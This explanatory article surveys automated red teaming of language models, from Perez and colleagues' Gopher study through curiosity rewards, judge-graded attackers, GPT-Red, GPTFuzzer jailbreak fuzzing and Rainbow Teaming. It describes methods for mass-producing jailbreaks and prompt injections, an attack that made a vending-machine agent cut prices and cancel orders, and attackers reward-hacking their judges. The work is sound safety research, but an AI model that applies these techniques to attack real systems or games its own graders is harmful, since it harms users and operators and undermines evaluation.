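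The noun phrases led to more specific causes, including a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data. In DeepMind's summary of the research, Perez and colleagues suggest removing such text before training the next model. They also suggest blocking phrases that often appear in harmful replies, adding an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's introductory text, and training the model to make its bad replies less likely.

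Some flagged replies are not obviously failures. The paper prints eight replies that the classifier rated offensive with the most confidence. In one, the chatbot says the world would be better if it had gone back in time and killed Hitler as a baby. In another, it insults racists and other bigots and says they are the only people it annoys.

Irving told Filan that the method can tolerate this as long as the classifier misses few real failures. That is a reasonable defence of using the classifier as a filter before human review. It doesn't justify the 3.7% figure, which comes directly from the classifier's labels, so the classifier's errors can make it too high or too low.

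### Leaks, contact details, bias and long conversations

The researchers then looked for four other kinds of harm, often with a simple rule in place of the trained classifier.

A search for leaked training data found 1,709 replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions that contained 13 consecutive words also found in Gopher's training data. In 821 of these replies, the matching words occurred only once in the training data, so a text doesn't have to be repeated to leak. A match isn't always harmful, and in 106 cases the question had asked for a quotation.

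To elicit contact details, they changed the heading of the attacker's list and generated 100,000 questions for each type of information. They then used search patterns to find anything in the replies that looked like a phone number, a US social security number, an email address or a home address.

| Type | Replies with a match | Different items | Items also in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
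| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Social security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Home addresses | 1 | 1 | Not given; apparently invented |

The last column matters most because an invented number usually harms nobody. Of the 32 social security numbers, 31 were clearly fake and one might have been real. The phone numbers included about 200 helplines, some of which the chatbot gave in the wrong context. The chatbot also gave a hospital's number as its own.

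The test for bias against groups was closer to a controlled experiment. The attacker separately generated names of groups and question templates with a gap for the name. The researchers put many groups into the same templates and compared how often the replies about each were offensive. The chatbot was more often offensive about majority groups, such as white men, than about several minorities. The researchers suspect the cause was its introductory text, which may have favoured minority groups whose values matched the text. The generated list of groups also included gnomes and people who like brunch, and the researchers recommend using the method only to produce candidates for a person to review.

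Finally, the researchers sampled 4,000 conversations of up to eight messages between the attacker and the chatbot for each method. With every adversarial method, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive if all the earlier ones had been, and Perez and colleagues recommend ending such conversations as early as possible. This is sensible, but the pattern doesn't prove that one offensive reply causes the next, because a conversation on an inflammatory subject would produce several in a row anyway.

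### When a search for failures becomes a measurement

Perez and colleagues present red teaming as a way to find faults, but they also treat a search that finds none as evidence of safety. They write that if no test case draws a harmful reply, "we have evidence the target LM is at low risk" on the kind of cases tested.

If none of n independently drawn test cases fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 500,000 questions, that would be six in a million. This limit applies only to questions from the same generator and to failures that the classifier can detect.

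The home address results show how easily the second condition can fail. The researchers found one match in 100,000 replies and concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of producing valid home addresses. Their search pattern required a number followed later by a city name from a list of 20,000, so it could miss an address in a village or one without a town. The low count may be right, but it depends on the pattern's true positive rate, which they don't report.

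A high count also needs careful interpretation. The share of flagged replies ranged from 3.7% to 42.3% across methods, even though the target model and the classifier stayed the same. Each figure depends on both the Gopher chatbot and the way it was questioned, so neither is the chatbot's overall failure rate.

Other researchers explicitly combined the two purposes that year. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the crowdworker project, set out to "simultaneously discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. It compared models of three sizes and four types, and found that larger models were harder to red team when they had been trained with human feedback.

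Numbers from a search can also change meaning as people repeat them. The Frontier Model Forum counts about 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses", but this matches the total number of zero-shot questions asked in the February 2022 paper, and only 18,444 of those (3.7%) drew flagged replies. The other methods don't account for the difference, because the paper's abstract puts the offensive replies in the tens of thousands.

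The Forum also wrote that few-shot generation, supervised training and reinforcement learning made the questions more difficult "while maintaining diversity". That is fair for few-shot generation, which raised Self-BLEU, a measure of how similar the questions are to each other, by only two points, but reinforcement learning at its most effective setting doubled the score.

### The same search on smaller models

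Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) tried the four methods on models that anyone could download in *No Offense Taken*. Their attacker was GPT-2 large, with about 770 million parameters, and their main target was the chatbot BlenderBot. They used the classifier from Xu and colleagues.

Perez and colleagues had trained their attacker on zero-shot failures. Srivastava and colleagues tried this too, but they also chained more of the methods together by training an attacker on few-shot failures. After reinforcement learning, the attacker that started from zero-shot failures drew offensive replies from BlenderBot 4.15% of the time, and the one that started from few-shot failures did so 68.91% of the time.

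The attacks again became less varied. A single sexual word appeared in 83% of the lines that the more successful attacker wrote. Those lines had a Self-BLEU of 59.5, well below the 84.4 that Perez and colleagues reported when 78% of their questions shared a word. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker can keep to one subject and still score as fairly varied on this measure. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are useless for finding racial or gender bias.

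They then tested two more chatbots, one based on the BART model and one trained on Twitter conversations. The table shows the share of replies flagged as offensive.

| Source of questions | BlenderBot | BART-based chatbot | Twitter-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.67% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot | 14.7% | 21.25% | 17.67% |
| Supervised, on few-shot failures | 42.05% | 48.4% | 34.59% |
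| Reinforcement learning after that | 68.91% | 74.49% | 44.90% |

Srivastava and colleagues point to the similar trend in all three columns. Anyone using the table to choose a chatbot would also notice that the Twitter-trained one looks the worst of the three on zero-shot questions and the best, by a wide margin, on the questions from reinforcement learning. The small gaps in the first row could be chance, but the reversal fits what the attackers were doing, since most of the last row measures how each chatbot responds to one sexual theme.

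The results depend on the classifier as much as on the questions. A classifier that detects sensitive topics such as drugs, politics and religion flagged 34.5% of BlenderBot's replies to zero-shot questions, about 20 times the share that the offensiveness classifier flagged.

### Building the classifier from the target's own output

All of these experiments started with an existing classifier. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object that this skips the hard part, because testers often start with only a rough idea of what a failure would look like, and a classifier trained on other data may not suit the model they are testing. The paper adds that if a classifier can already recognise the failures efficiently, the developer could use it to filter the model's training data or its replies, and red teaming would contribute little.

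The second half of the objection is right about social security numbers, which a developer can block with a few lines of code, but it is weaker for offensive language. A classifier that flags too many harmless replies would be a poor filter for a product but could still be a good one for a reviewer, which is how Irving described its role. The search also found causes of bad replies, such as the repeated joke, that blocking individual replies would not have removed.

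The alternative that Casper and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. *Explore.* Collect a large sample of the target model's output, group similar sentences by the model's internal representation of them, and draw equally from each group so that rare behaviour is represented.
2. *Establish.* Have people label the sample, decide in the process what counts as a failure, and train a classifier on the labels.
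3. *Exploit.* Train an attacker by reinforcement learning, with that classifier supplying the reward.

They added a second term to the reward, which increases when the attacker writes prompts that differ from others in the same batch. Later experiments developed such novelty rewards much further.

Their first experiment checked that the steps work together. The target was GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and an existing toxicity classifier replaced the human labellers. The classifier flagged fewer than 1% of the 80,000 sentences the target wrote unprompted, and an average of 31% of its output after prompts from the two trained attackers. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, the attacker did little but repeat two words and none of the resulting text was toxic, so giving up variety did not make the prompts harder for the target.

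The second experiment tests the objection itself. The researchers tried to make GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, produce false statements. They collected 20,000 statements from it and paid people to label each one as true or false by common knowledge. Many statements turned out to be opinions, or too vague or obscure to judge, so the researchers added a third label, "neither". Two people labelled each statement. The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of the statements and contradicted each other outright on 11.7%. In total, 60% of the statements counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

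For comparison, Casper and colleagues ran the same search with two other classifiers. They trained one on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 true and false claims, to represent the ready-made approach. They trained the other on the same 20,000 statements with labels from ChatGPT, which matched the human labels only 54% of the time. The table scores each search with the classifier used in that search.

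| Training labels | Flagged as false before the search | Flagged as false after the search | What the attacker drew out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Text about US party politics |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, with no apparent tendency to be false |
| ChatGPT, on GPT-3's statements | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense, with no apparent tendency to be false |

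The CREAK search had the highest success rate of the three, but it found practically nothing that the researchers were looking for, because the attacker had learned to produce text that the classifier mislabels. A classifier trained only on true and false claims has to label everything as one or the other, including text that makes no claim. Casper and colleagues credit the "neither" label with making their own classifier harder to exploit.

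Their own result is less secure than the table suggests. On held-out statements, their classifier correctly identified 90% of the true ones but only 44% of the false ones and 19% of those labelled "neither". They argue that accuracy matters less than whether the classifier gives the attacker a useful reward. The attacker's prompts then converged on politics, a subject that hardly appeared among the labelled statements. Casper and colleagues read this as a sign that the classifier had generalised well, but it could equally mean that the classifier was unreliable on unfamiliar material. Several of the completions they print are garbled, and they had told the labellers to mark ungrammatical sentences as "neither". The 74% would be more convincing if people had labelled a sample of those completions too.

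The researchers also knew from the beginning that they were looking for false statements, and labelling helped them refine what that meant. They leave for future work the case where testers have no idea beforehand what the failures will be.

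## Experiments that train the attacker with a judge's score

A classifier's mistakes do more damage when its score also trains the attacker. Training makes the attacker more likely to generate rewarded test cases, whether the reward came from a real failure or from a harmless reply that the classifier mislabelled.

Suppose 300 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are real failures, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 270 real failures and 97 harmless replies, so about a quarter of the flagged replies are false alarms. If most of those false alarms concern one subject, and almost any question about it produces a flagged reply, training can move the attacker onto that subject until nearly every flagged reply is a false alarm, even though the classifier hasn't changed. This is more likely with a safer target, because real failures are harder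 to find while false alarms are as easy to trigger as before.

Casper and colleagues trained an attacker with a ready-made classifier of true and false claims, but the attacker ended up with nonsense that the classifier labelled as false. Later researchers redesigned the reward, first to stop the attacker from repeating one successful question and then to hold it to a specific goal.

### Paying the attacker for novelty

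In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) built on the reinforcement learning that Perez and colleagues had used, which produced repetitive questions. To reduce the repetition, they added curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards a learning program for trying things it hasn't tried before.

The attacker, π, receives some opening text z and writes a test case x, and the target replies with y. Training maximises the average value of

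R(y) − β·KL(π, π₀) − λ·log π(x given z) + B₁(x) + B₂(x)

- *Harm score.* R(y) is a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic.
- *Drift penalty.* The KL term is the penalty that Perez and colleagues also used, for drift from the starting model, π₀. Its weight, β, was only 0.001.
- *Entropy bonus.* The term −log π is larger for test cases that the attacker was unlikely to write. With λ at 0.01, a one-in-a-thousand test case earns about 0.07 and a one-in-a-billion test case about 0.21.
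- *Novelty of wording.* B₁ is minus the Self-BLEU score of the test case against every earlier one in the training run.
- *Novelty of meaning.* B₂ does the same with cosine similarity. A separate model turns each test case into a vector, and vectors that point in similar directions usually belong to sentences with similar meanings.

The entropy bonus ignores earlier test cases, so an attacker that picks at random among twenty old questions still earns it, whereas the novelty terms penalise the repeats. Suppose the reward is just the harm score minus the similarity in wording to earlier test cases, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact repeat that draws a reply scored 0.9 for harm earns −0.1, while a test case with a harm score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3 earns 0.2. A test case that draws a harmless reply but resembles nothing earlier earns 0, which is also more than the repeat earns. Hong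 and colleagues acknowledge that testers must tune the weights to keep novelty from dominating the reward.

The attacker was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. Its first target was another small GPT-2, adapted to film reviews. The attacker received the first four words of a review and added a few more to make the target's continuation toxic. For the next two targets, the instruction-following models GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, the researchers added a penalty for gibberish. They generated 100,000 test cases in the film-review experiment and 40,000 in the others, and ran each method three times.

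They compared their attacker with zero-shot and few-shot generation, ordinary reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning with a different reward for variety. They measured quality as the share of all test cases generated during training that drew a reply above a toxicity threshold. They measured variety only among these successful test cases, since an attacker can easily produce varied test cases if they don't have to succeed.

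On film reviews, the curiosity-trained attacker drew about as many toxic replies as the other reinforcement-learning methods, with much more varied test cases. On the two instruction-following models, it drew more toxic replies and its test cases were more varied. The researchers suspect that exploration helped more there because toxic replies were harder to find. Simpler remedies worked less well. A heavier drift penalty increased variety but reduced quality, more random sampling gave a smaller gain in variety, and the entropy bonus alone did not make the wording more varied.

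One of the comparisons may be unfair. Hong and colleagues credit the rival variety reward to Casper and colleagues and describe it as rewarding varied *replies* from the target. Casper and colleagues' paper describes a reward for varied *prompts*, which is closer to what the curiosity method does. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, reports that novelty rewards based on the meaning of past test cases help at first but lose their effect as training continues.

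The last target was Llama 2 chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. Meta reported that a classifier called ToxiGen rated 0% of the model's replies to an existing set of prompts as toxic. The curiosity-trained attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the same classifier rated as toxic.

The paper prints four of these replies in its main text, and none reads as toxic. The highest-scoring one, rated 94% likely to be toxic, politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor. The others object that the question makes no sense or that its subject is impossible. The model had instructions to explain when a question was incoherent, so training may have pushed the attacker toward muddled questions because this classifier wrongly scores the polite corrections as toxic. These four examples don't show what the other 192 replies were like, but the 196 needed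 a human check before being counted as failures.

The researchers also asked 16 people to try. None of their 100 total attempts drew a reply rated above 50%, which the paper presents as a sign of automation's strength. If the attacker made 40,000 attempts here too, its success rate was about 0.5%, and 100 attempts at that rate would all fail about 61% of the time. People trying to provoke insults would also have had little reason to ask muddled questions.

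### A grader for every goal

A single toxicity score doesn't indicate which kind of failure an attacker should look for. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) separated the choice of goal from the attack in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to produce thousands of goals, each with a criterion for success, and then trained an attacker to achieve them.

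Each criterion becomes a yes-or-no question for a judge model, such as whether a reply urges the user to exercise daily. The attacker's reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". The researchers call this a rule-based reward. It needs no labelled examples, so every goal can have its own grader.

The complete reward is a product of four scores:

success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

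Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker can't make up for a very low score on one by doing well on the others. The example is a plain, usually ineffective attack written for the goal, and staying close to it keeps the attacker on topic. The brevity score discourages the attacker from padding its test cases with arbitrary text to make them look more varied. The researchers considered brevity less important than the other criteria, so its score never falls below 0.5.

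The third score comes from the multi-step part of the method. In training, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal and sees its earlier attempts and how well they did. From the second attempt on, it earns more for a test case that differs from the most similar earlier one. The full version of the method compares only style. It represents each test case as a vector, removes the directions that the goals in the batch account for, and measures similarity in what is left. Two prompts on different subjects therefore count as similar if they follow the same template.

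The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were models without safety training that were about the size of GPT-3.5. One task was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads, such as a web page, to make the target do something the user didn't ask for. The researchers trained the attacker on web pages, using 4,664 goals, and tested it on the output of software functions, using 1,102 new goals.

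The untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts. Training with the per-goal graders raised this to 32%, and the multi-step method reached 42%, or 35% when it rewarded variety of style. Overall variety fell only slightly, from 0.23 to between 0.20 and 0.21 on a measure based on cosine similarity. The same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the final score, so the success rates include any grading mistakes that the attacker learned to provoke.

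The other task was to make the target produce unsafe text. The researchers turned a collection of people's attempts at this into 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. The success part of the reward was the average of two scores, one from the goal's own grader and one from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which is designed to detect unsafe text of any kind. The main results measure success with the moderation classifier alone, but the paper also reports success as measured by the goal graders.

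| Attacker | Success by moderation classifier | Success by goal grader | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | Not given | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on the moderation score | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal graders, single-step | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goal graders, multi-step | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
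| Goal graders, multi-step, rewarded for style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The paper's main result is that the multi-step attackers wrote more varied test cases while keeping most of their success. The attackers usually got an unsafe reply, but by the goal graders' scores it was seldom the one they were supposed to get. Beutel and colleagues found that training often optimised for the moderation score and very little for the goal.

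Averaging the two scores probably made this easier. An attacker with full marks for moderation and zero for the goal still earns half of the available success score, whereas multiplying the scores would have given it zero. The researchers mention multiplication as an alternative that would make the attacker learn differently.

The right column to use depends on the purpose of the test. The 86% fairly describes the multi-step attacker for a developer who wants to find any unsafe reply to fix. If the developer instead wants to know whether the target resists each of 654 requests, the 3% is the relevant figure, and the single-step method ranks first.

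The results also varied between training runs, and the curiosity method's 69% had a spread of 42 percentage points over three runs. Its test cases had higher measured variety than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, but they looked fairly uniform to the researchers who read them. When only the best of an attacker's ten attempts at each goal counted, ordinary reinforcement learning and the multi-step approaches both reached 100%, so best-of-K success no longer separated them.

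### Reusing a trained attacker

Other methods use a judge's score to guide repeated revisions of a prompt at test time, without training an attacker. They start over for each goal and target, whereas a trained attacker may be reusable.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues tested whether an attacker model trained on one set of goals could be reused on others. At NVIDIA, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive language. A larger model wrote a scoring rubric for each goal, and a judge model applied it. They then tested the attacker on six new goals, all involving code, such as writing malware or importing software packages that don't exist.

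The trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time on new prompts for the training goals, up from 33.89% before training. On the unseen goals, its success rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. An attacker trained against a different target did better on the unseen goals, at 37.8%, although it had looked weaker in validation.

Some of the improvement carried over to unseen goals, but the gain shrank from 51 percentage points to about eight. The reason is unclear because the researchers changed the scorer along with the goals. They scored the familiar goals with the rubrics and the unseen ones with garak, an open-source testing tool that relies largely on fixed text patterns. Changing the scorer is a good check on whether the attacker has merely learned to score well on the rubrics, but part of the drop could come from garak being stricter or narrower. Some unseen goals scored zero before and after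 training because the automatic prompt-writing step had changed the goal into something garak didn't check for.

Newer, more robust targets are also harder to train against because attacks on them rarely succeed. Many recent methods make several attempts at the same goal and reward each one relative to the group's average. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) points out that if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the attacker learns nothing. With 12 attempts per goal and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success each time, about 99 groups in 100 would be useless for training.

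OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes training an attacker and its targets together. The attacker starts as GPT-5.5 and learns by self-play. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, while the defending models earn theirs for resisting and finishing their original task. The attacker can try ideas on the defender before it submits a final attack. This training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

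In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained against, and it was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. In another run, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had learned each defender's particular weaknesses.

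The same result is a reason for caution about turning such attacks into a static test set. When Wallace and colleagues replayed saved attacks against GPT models that were not used in the training run, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

In a repeat of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, and its success rate had fallen steadily against GPT-5.6's predecessors. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and the models since GPT-5.2 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners. The falling rate could therefore reflect robustness to attacks in general or only to this family of attackers.

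The researchers tried to separate the two by testing GPT-5.6 on attacks, datasets and kinds of task that they had kept out of training, and it resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks. It also resisted every human-written attack from the competition. One had been recorded as a success, but a person found that this was a grading error. These results favour general robustness, but the human attackers had written their prompts for other models. A stronger test would give a new attacker from another developer the same chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

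### Learning the judge's mistakes

Beutel and colleagues warned in 2024 that an attacker could be counted as successful for finding a weakness in the grader instead of the target, a problem known as reward hacking. They had anecdotal evidence that narrower criteria reduce it, and later experiments give this some support.

Padmakumar and colleagues saw little reward hacking when they trained the attacker on many goals with different rubrics. In earlier trials with one goal and one garak detector as the reward, the attacks were simpler and more of them exploited the detector. An attacker that must satisfy many rubrics has less to gain from a flaw in any one of them. They judged the extent of reward hacking by reading examples, and had no human labels for the final results.

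Attackers can also exploit a rule written in code. In some of the GPT-Red experiments, a program checked whether the target had broken an instruction, such as a ban on certain symbols. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases, in which the program counted an ordinary reply as a violation.

The GPT-Red researchers also rejected invalid attacks before scoring them. An attack earned no reward if it altered something a realistic attacker couldn't reach. In the tests for harmful answers, they excluded prompts that already contained the harmful material and only asked the target to translate or rephrase it. Otherwise, an attacker could get a high harm score for a reply that gave the user no new information.

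Another precaution is to score the final results with a different judge. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains an attacker to hold longer conversations, calls reliance on imperfect judges a fundamental challenge. It evaluated the finished attacker with a separate judge model, GPT-4o, and found substantial agreement between automated scores and human judgments. A second judge catches the first judge's mistakes only when it doesn't share them. The human check matters more, particularly because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attributes some reported gains in attack success to judge errors.

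*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, is the most detailed study of a judge's mistakes inside a training loop. Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services system. In each round, the attacker made 12 attempts at each of four goals. For many goals, a judge model scored how far the reply complied with the relevant policy. They examined the labels given by one judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

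The researchers searched the records for attacks that the judge had scored as successes, but where its explanation suggested it had detected some other misbehaviour. They found 274. One researcher checked each case against its goal and found that the attacker had not achieved it in any of them. They give an invented example in which the goal is to get a cake recipe and the reply leaks someone's contact details. The leak would be a real failure, but counting it as a success for the recipe goal would train the attacker to repeat an attack that had not worked.

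Liu and colleagues caution that they chose the 274 for looking suspicious, so the count can't be used to estimate how often the judge was wrong. They add that a judge's error doesn't show that the attacker had learned to cause it. Showing that would require labeling random samples from early and late in training and checking whether the share of false successes rises.

The researchers also compared replacements for the judge. After training on Opus's labels, a small model called Laya agreed with Opus on 92.3% of replies, up from 52.7%, but it may also have learned to repeat Opus's mistakes. A different model, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes, or 81%. It rejected only about a third of all the successes Opus had credited, so strictness alone doesn't explain the result.

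The attacker could also earn undeserved reward when the target's reply was judged correctly. One task was to hide a particular piece of personal data in text so that a detector would miss it. The easiest way to avoid detection would have been to leave the data out, so the researchers gave no reward unless the text contained it.

### What a higher success rate can show

These experiments work well for comparing search methods under one scorer. A large, repeatable difference, like the one between reinforcement learning with and without curiosity rewards on Dolly-v2-7B, is good evidence that one method finds more of what that scorer flags.

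The success rate is a poor estimate of harm outside the experiment. Padmakumar and colleagues note that one of their garak detectors, which looks for control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, also counts codes that only change the colour of text. Their malware examples would still need a person to run the code. Neither problem invalidates the comparison between attackers.

Evidence of harm has to come from what happens after the reply. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then let it attack the real one. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The experiment covered only one system, but the price change was visible without a judge model.

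## Fuzzing and evolutionary search

Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that alters inputs and keeps the useful alterations. It lets a tester improve a search without training an attacker model. Fuzzers depend on two signals that ordinary programs produce and language models don't, so researchers had to find substitutes for both.

### From line noise to code coverage

In the late 1980s, rain on a phone line added stray characters to commands a computer scientist was typing from home, and the characters crashed basic UNIX programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) turned this accident into a test in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities, including text editors and compilers, on seven versions of UNIX. On every version they tested at length, between a quarter and a third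 of the utilities crashed or hung.

The researchers counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, without checking its output. This made the test easy to run, because nobody had to specify the correct output. The random characters also didn't depend on a program's earlier responses, so the failure rates for different versions of UNIX are roughly comparable. The researchers expected others to reuse the bugs as test cases for judging better testing methods.

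Classic fuzz testing still finds faults. Miller and two colleagues repeated an earlier fuzzing experiment and reported in 2020 that 9 of 74 Linux utilities crashed or hung (It Will Never Work in Theory, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, 2021).

Random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. Suppose an image viewer checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A random file passes all four checks about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as American Fuzzy Lop (2013), records which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps any altered input that reaches a new part. A file with the right first byte gets one check further, so the fuzzer keeps it and works on the second byte. At an average of 256 tries per byte, it needs about 1,000 tries in all. Most of the files it keeps don't crash anything,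 but they bring the search closer to untested code.

### What a language model lacks

A language model doesn't crash when it gives a harmful answer. A classifier or judge model has to recognise the failure instead.

Code coverage is harder to replace. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, and almost every prompt runs through the same code, so code coverage would be about the same after one prompt as after a million. The nearest equivalent is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests has activated. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold on any test. The paper calls the use of such measures on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, largely unexplored.

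*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ordinary queries and jailbreaks produce significantly different neuron coverage. This difference could help a developer detect attacks, but it is weaker evidence that covering more neurons makes a test more thorough. Code coverage is useful because a bug in a line of code can't cause a failure until the line runs, but one neuron may take part in many behaviours, both good and bad. Outside testers also usually can't see a commercial model's neurons. Most red teamers measure the variety of their prompts instead.

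### GPTFuzzer

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted the fuzzing loop to jailbreaks. They treated a jailbreak as a harmful question inside a reusable template, and altered only the template. Their pool of starting templates, or seeds, held 77 that people had written. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a seed from the pool.
2. Have a language model alter it.
3. Insert a question and send the result to the target.
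4. Have a classifier decide whether the reply is a failure.
5. Add the altered template to the pool if it succeeded, and discard it otherwise.

The choice of seed matters because the number of queries is limited. A fuzzer that always chose the most successful seed would never learn whether an untried one was better. Yu and colleagues started from a standard rule that gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

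score = average reward + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen this seed, and c sets how much weight to give to seeds with few tries. The reward can be the share of questions on which an altered version succeeded. Take three invented seeds after 100 rounds, with c at 0.5:

| Seed | Times chosen | Average reward | Bonus for few tries | Score |
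|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| B | 36 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| C | 4 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The fuzzer picks C, even though nothing made from C has worked, because four tries are too few to rule it out. If the next five tries also fail, C's score drops to 0.48 and the fuzzer picks A, now at 0.50.

The rule still tended to concentrate on one successful seed and its descendants, so Yu and colleagues arranged the templates in a family tree and applied the formula at each fork. Their version sometimes stops partway down the tree to reuse an older template, and it gives a smaller reward for successes deeper in the tree. Against Llama 2 7B, the best template from this method succeeded on 60% of 100 questions, compared with 55% for the original rule and 37% for random choice. The advantage over random choice is large, but the five-question gap over the original rule could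 be chance.

To build the classifier, the researchers gave ChatGPT all 7,700 combinations of template and question, labelled the replies by hand, and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on most of them. On 1,540 replies to questions held out of training, RoBERTa matched the human labels 96.2% of the time, with a true positive rate of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 2.7%. GPT-4 matched them 92.0% of the time, with a false positive rate of 8.2%, and took almost an hour and a half, compared with 37 seconds for RoBERTa.

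The figures imply that roughly 35% of those 1,540 replies were real failures. If a target failed only 1% of the time, the same error rates would produce nearly three false alarms for every real failure. The error rates may also differ for other models' replies, since the researchers measured them only on ChatGPT's.

The main results are dated because they describe models from 2023. Against Llama 2 7B, the best human-written template worked on 20 of the 100 questions. The best fuzzed template worked on 60, and at least one of the five best fuzzed templates worked on 87. Even when the fuzzer started only with templates that had never worked on this model, it produced one that worked on 53. In a separate experiment, the researchers searched against three models at once and tried the five best templates on 100 new questions. At least one of the five succeeded on more than 90% of the questions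 against Claude 2 and more than 60% against GPT-4.

The 60% is the result of heavy selection, although it looks like a one-shot success rate. The search used its budget of 50,000 queries to try 500 altered templates on all 100 questions, and the 60% is the best template's success rate on those same questions, which had guided the search. The experiment with new questions avoids this reuse.

GPTFuzzer has an equivalent of the crash in software fuzzing, but not of the coverage signal. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, whereas GPTFuzzer keeps only templates that succeed, even if they closely resemble others in the pool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their templates often share expressions or structures, and that the method has trouble finding new patterns of attack.

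### A cell for every kind of attack

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps its prompts varied by storing them in an archive laid out as a grid, with ten risk categories, such as fraud, along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The design adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015.

In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts do poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The program discards the rewrite if it is too similar to the original, which happened about 24% of the time. Otherwise the target model replies to it, and a judge model compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply in the cell.

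Prompts therefore compete only within their own cell, so a strong prompt for an easy combination can't replace a mediocre one for a difficult combination. The mediocre prompt can also become the starting point for a better prompt in another cell. A version that ignored stored prompts did worse, and so did one that altered prompts only within their own cells.

The researchers had the judge compare replies instead of scoring them because a score has a maximum. When they used the score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, the search soon reached that maximum and almost stopped updating the archive. The resulting prompts did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4. This resembles what happens when a trained attacker learns its judge's mistakes.

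A smaller, made-up grid shows how filled cells measure coverage. "Unsafe" means the stored prompt draws an unsafe reply, and "safe" means it doesn't.

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Self-harm | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Hate | Safe | Unsafe | Empty |

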